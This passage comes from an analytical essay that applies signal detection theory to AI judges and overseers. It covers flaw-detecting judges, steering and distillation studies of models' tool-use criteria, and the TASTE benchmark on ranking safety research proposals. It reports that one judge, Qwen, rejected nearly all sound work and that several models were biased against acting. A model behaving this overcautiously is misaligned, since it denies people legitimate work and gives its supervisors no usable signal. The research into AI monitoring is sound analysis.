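Pooling the five judges doesn't resolve this. Their pooled d' rises from 2.42 to 2.68 only because misses fall from about four in 285 flaws to none. The pooled d' also looks better than Qwen's partly because the correction gives a perfect score a higher z in larger samples, 2.92 for 285 trials compared with 2.38 for 57.

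The evidence for a criterion shift is stronger for Gemma. Its published figures imply that it caught 54 of 57 flaws without an account and all 57 with the longest one, while its false-alarm rate rose from 37% to 58%. Hit and false-alarm rates should both rise when a judge becomes stricter, and d' went from about 1.9 to 2.2. However, the increase in hits comes from only three verdicts.

The judges named the right violation 98% of the time, which also suggests that they detected the flaws rather than rejecting work blindly. But Qwen rejected nearly all of the sound work too, so a supervisor could learn almost nothing from its verdict alone.

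The two readings predict different results from recalibration. If Qwen's d' is still 2.1, moving its criterion to the midpoint would make it right about 85% of the time on a balanced set. If d' is 0.6, the same move would give about 62%. Testing the judge on subtler flaws, which it sometimes misses, would show which reading is correct. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test concealed errors.

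Recalibration also requires a graded signal. Qwen's stated confidence averaged 94 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected sound work and 95 when it correctly accepted it. Gemma's was 16 points lower for wrong rejections than for correct acceptances, so sending its least confident rejections to a person might work, but only if its stated confidence is also lower for wrong rejections than for correct ones.

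By the same corrected formulas, adding names to the excerpts raised Qwen's d' with the longest account from about 0.7 to 2.0. The estimate has the same weakness, but an increase makes sense because a judge that doesn't know which restaurant was expensive has less evidence for telling a sound recommendation from a flawed one. So the names probably worked by supplying evidence as well as by making the judge less suspicious.

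### Trying to move one parameter at a time

Dong and colleagues tried to change the criterion and discriminability separately in models that decide whether to use a tool. An overseer's decision about whether to intervene has the same form, although these models were not checking another system's work.

Their test, FLIPACT, computes the evidence for each question by a rule, so that the criterion has the same zero point for every model. A question describes the state of an object, names a tool, and asks whether using it would be wise. The state is a whole number v with the goal at zero, and the tool moves it by one to three steps. The evidence score is how much closer the tool brings the state to the goal:

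ΔU = |v before| − |v after|

A very dry room is at −2. A humidifier that adds two steps brings it to zero, for a score of +2, so the answer is yes. An industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps takes it to −5, for a score of −3, so the answer is no. In a dangerously wet room at +3, the humidifier scores −2 and the dehumidifier +3. The model needs the same knowledge of the tools in all four questions, and only the state of the room changes the answer.

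The researchers then fit each model's share of "yes" answers to a curve:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(ΔU − τ)])

The slope a measures discriminability. The criterion τ is the score at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, and a positive τ means the model is biased against acting. Across 44 open-weight models, the slope generally rose with size within a model family, but size did not determine τ. Two 24-billion-parameter releases of Mistral Small had τ values of +2.18 and −1.10.

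The separation is less clean than the formula suggests. Models responded to whether the score was negative but hardly to how large it was, so a step function would fit their answers as well as this curve does. In 9 of the 21 models with the best-determined criteria, the share of "yes" answers never reached one half, so τ is an extrapolation for those models. Dong and colleagues therefore rely on the sign and rank of τ.

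They tried three interventions. The first, steering, adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activations while it generates an answer. It moved the criterion, c, toward action in all five models in the main test, When2Call. Mistral Small called the tool in 55% of cases, up from 37%, and its c fell from +0.39 to −0.13. The researchers chose the steering strength from settings that kept d' within 25% of its original value, which is partly why d' stayed stable. In a wider set of 16 models, 11 moved significantly toward action, but only 4 passed both checks that the effect was specific to this direction.

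Distillation made the change permanent by training a model to match the answers of its steered copy. For comparison, the researchers trained the original models on the correct answers.

| Model | Before | After distillation | After training on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | a 0.47, τ +2.33 | a 0.55, τ −2.11 | a 1.09, τ −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | a 0.75, τ +1.88 | a 0.73, τ +0.86 | a 1.22, τ +0.18 |
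| Gemma 3 12B | a 0.36, τ +2.17 | a 0.35, τ +0.30 | a 1.56, τ −0.41 |
| Mistral Small 24B | a 0.59, τ +3.47 | a 0.42, τ +0.19 | a 1.16, τ +0.08 |

Distillation changed τ substantially but produced no statistically significant change in the slope, a. A test of whether a had stayed the same was conclusive for only two of the four models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, and Mistral's slope fell by more than a quarter. Results from other benchmarks are more reassuring. The distilled models became more ready to act in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers could score, while the area under the ROC curve changed by no more than about 0.02 on the five benchmarks where they could measure it.

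Training on correct answers raised a in every model and improved accuracy by 17 to 24 points, compared with 1 to 5 points for distillation. It also moved τ close to zero. Part of that change follows from the increase in a, because the log odds of "yes" at a score of zero are −aτ. If those odds stay the same, τ moves toward zero as a grows. For Qwen3-8B, this effect alone would have reduced τ from 2.33 to about 1.0, but τ fell to −0.02, so the criterion moved as well.

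The gain in discriminability did not carry over to the other benchmarks, where d' rose for some models and fell for others, much as it did after training on shuffled answers. The criterion shift was easier to reproduce there, but it helped only when the model's original criterion for acting was too strict. Steering five models toward action lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. Using 50 labeled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of steering reduced that number to one. Adding a constant, chosen the same way, to the score of one answer word worked about as well, so an evaluator may not need access to a model's activations to recalibrate it.

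### Judging research proposals

Recalibration helps little when the judge can barely tell the options apart. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a skill that matters if AI systems are to direct such research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart.

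The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate 77% for people, based on scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who supplied the label. Assuming no position bias, these figures correspond to a d' of 0.36 for the model and 1.04 for people.

Position bias affected the models' stated probabilities, which changed by up to 25 percentage points when the proposals were swapped. The benchmark averages the probabilities over both orders before choosing a winner, which cancels most of a constant bias. Models whose probabilities changed more also scored lower, but position bias may not have caused their errors. As with flips on hard pairs, the same bias has a larger effect when a model's preference is weaker. A bias of 0.5 in log odds shifts the probability by 24 points between orders if the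 model has no preference, but by 5 points if its preference is 3 in log odds.

Noise in the labels lowers both values of d'. Suppose the labels and the other researchers pick the better proposal equally often and make independent errors. Agreement of 77% then means each is right 87% of the time, and a model that agrees with the labels 60% of the time is right 64% of the time. The values of d' become 1.6 for the researchers and 0.5 for the model, so the true gap would be wider than it looks. However, if the researchers share mistaken preferences, their agreement will overstate their accuracy, and the estimate for people will be too high.

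The small number of pairs is a more serious problem. The 95% interval for Fable 5 runs from about 50% to 70%, or from 0 to 0.74 in d'. The true uncertainty is larger because the pairs reuse 50 proposals and one researcher supplied about 40% of the labels. Fable 5 is also the highest scorer of the 19 models. If all 19 guessed independently on 92 pairs, their scores would have a standard deviation of 5.2 points and the best would typically reach about 60%. The actual scores averaged 52%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points.

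Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, for a d' of 0.70.

That leaves only about 4 correct choices among the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that on such pairs, models favored the proposal that answered the question more directly, even though they were told to disregard this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. The overall d' of 0.36 therefore seems to combine fair discrimination on most pairs with a steady preference for the more direct answer on the rest. Changing what the judge sees can reduce that preference without a more capable model.

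Newer models did not close the gap. Of the models in the study released after Fable 5, Kimi K3 scored 59%, Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%. With 92 pairs, a score a few points under 50% is compatible with guessing. A score reliably under 50% would mean the model could tell the proposals apart but preferred the ones the researchers had rejected.

Researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs before discussion and without selecting for confidence, so the 77% figure does not describe researchers in general. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a co-author drew a narrower conclusion, that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals. A reader objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models used few tokens and no web search.

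Agreement with experts also can't show whether a model that disagrees with them has a different stable preference or no stable preference. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) separates these cases using 80 pairs of possible next steps from 19 machine-learning papers. It controls the order of the options and counts unstable choices separately from stable disagreements with the papers' authors.
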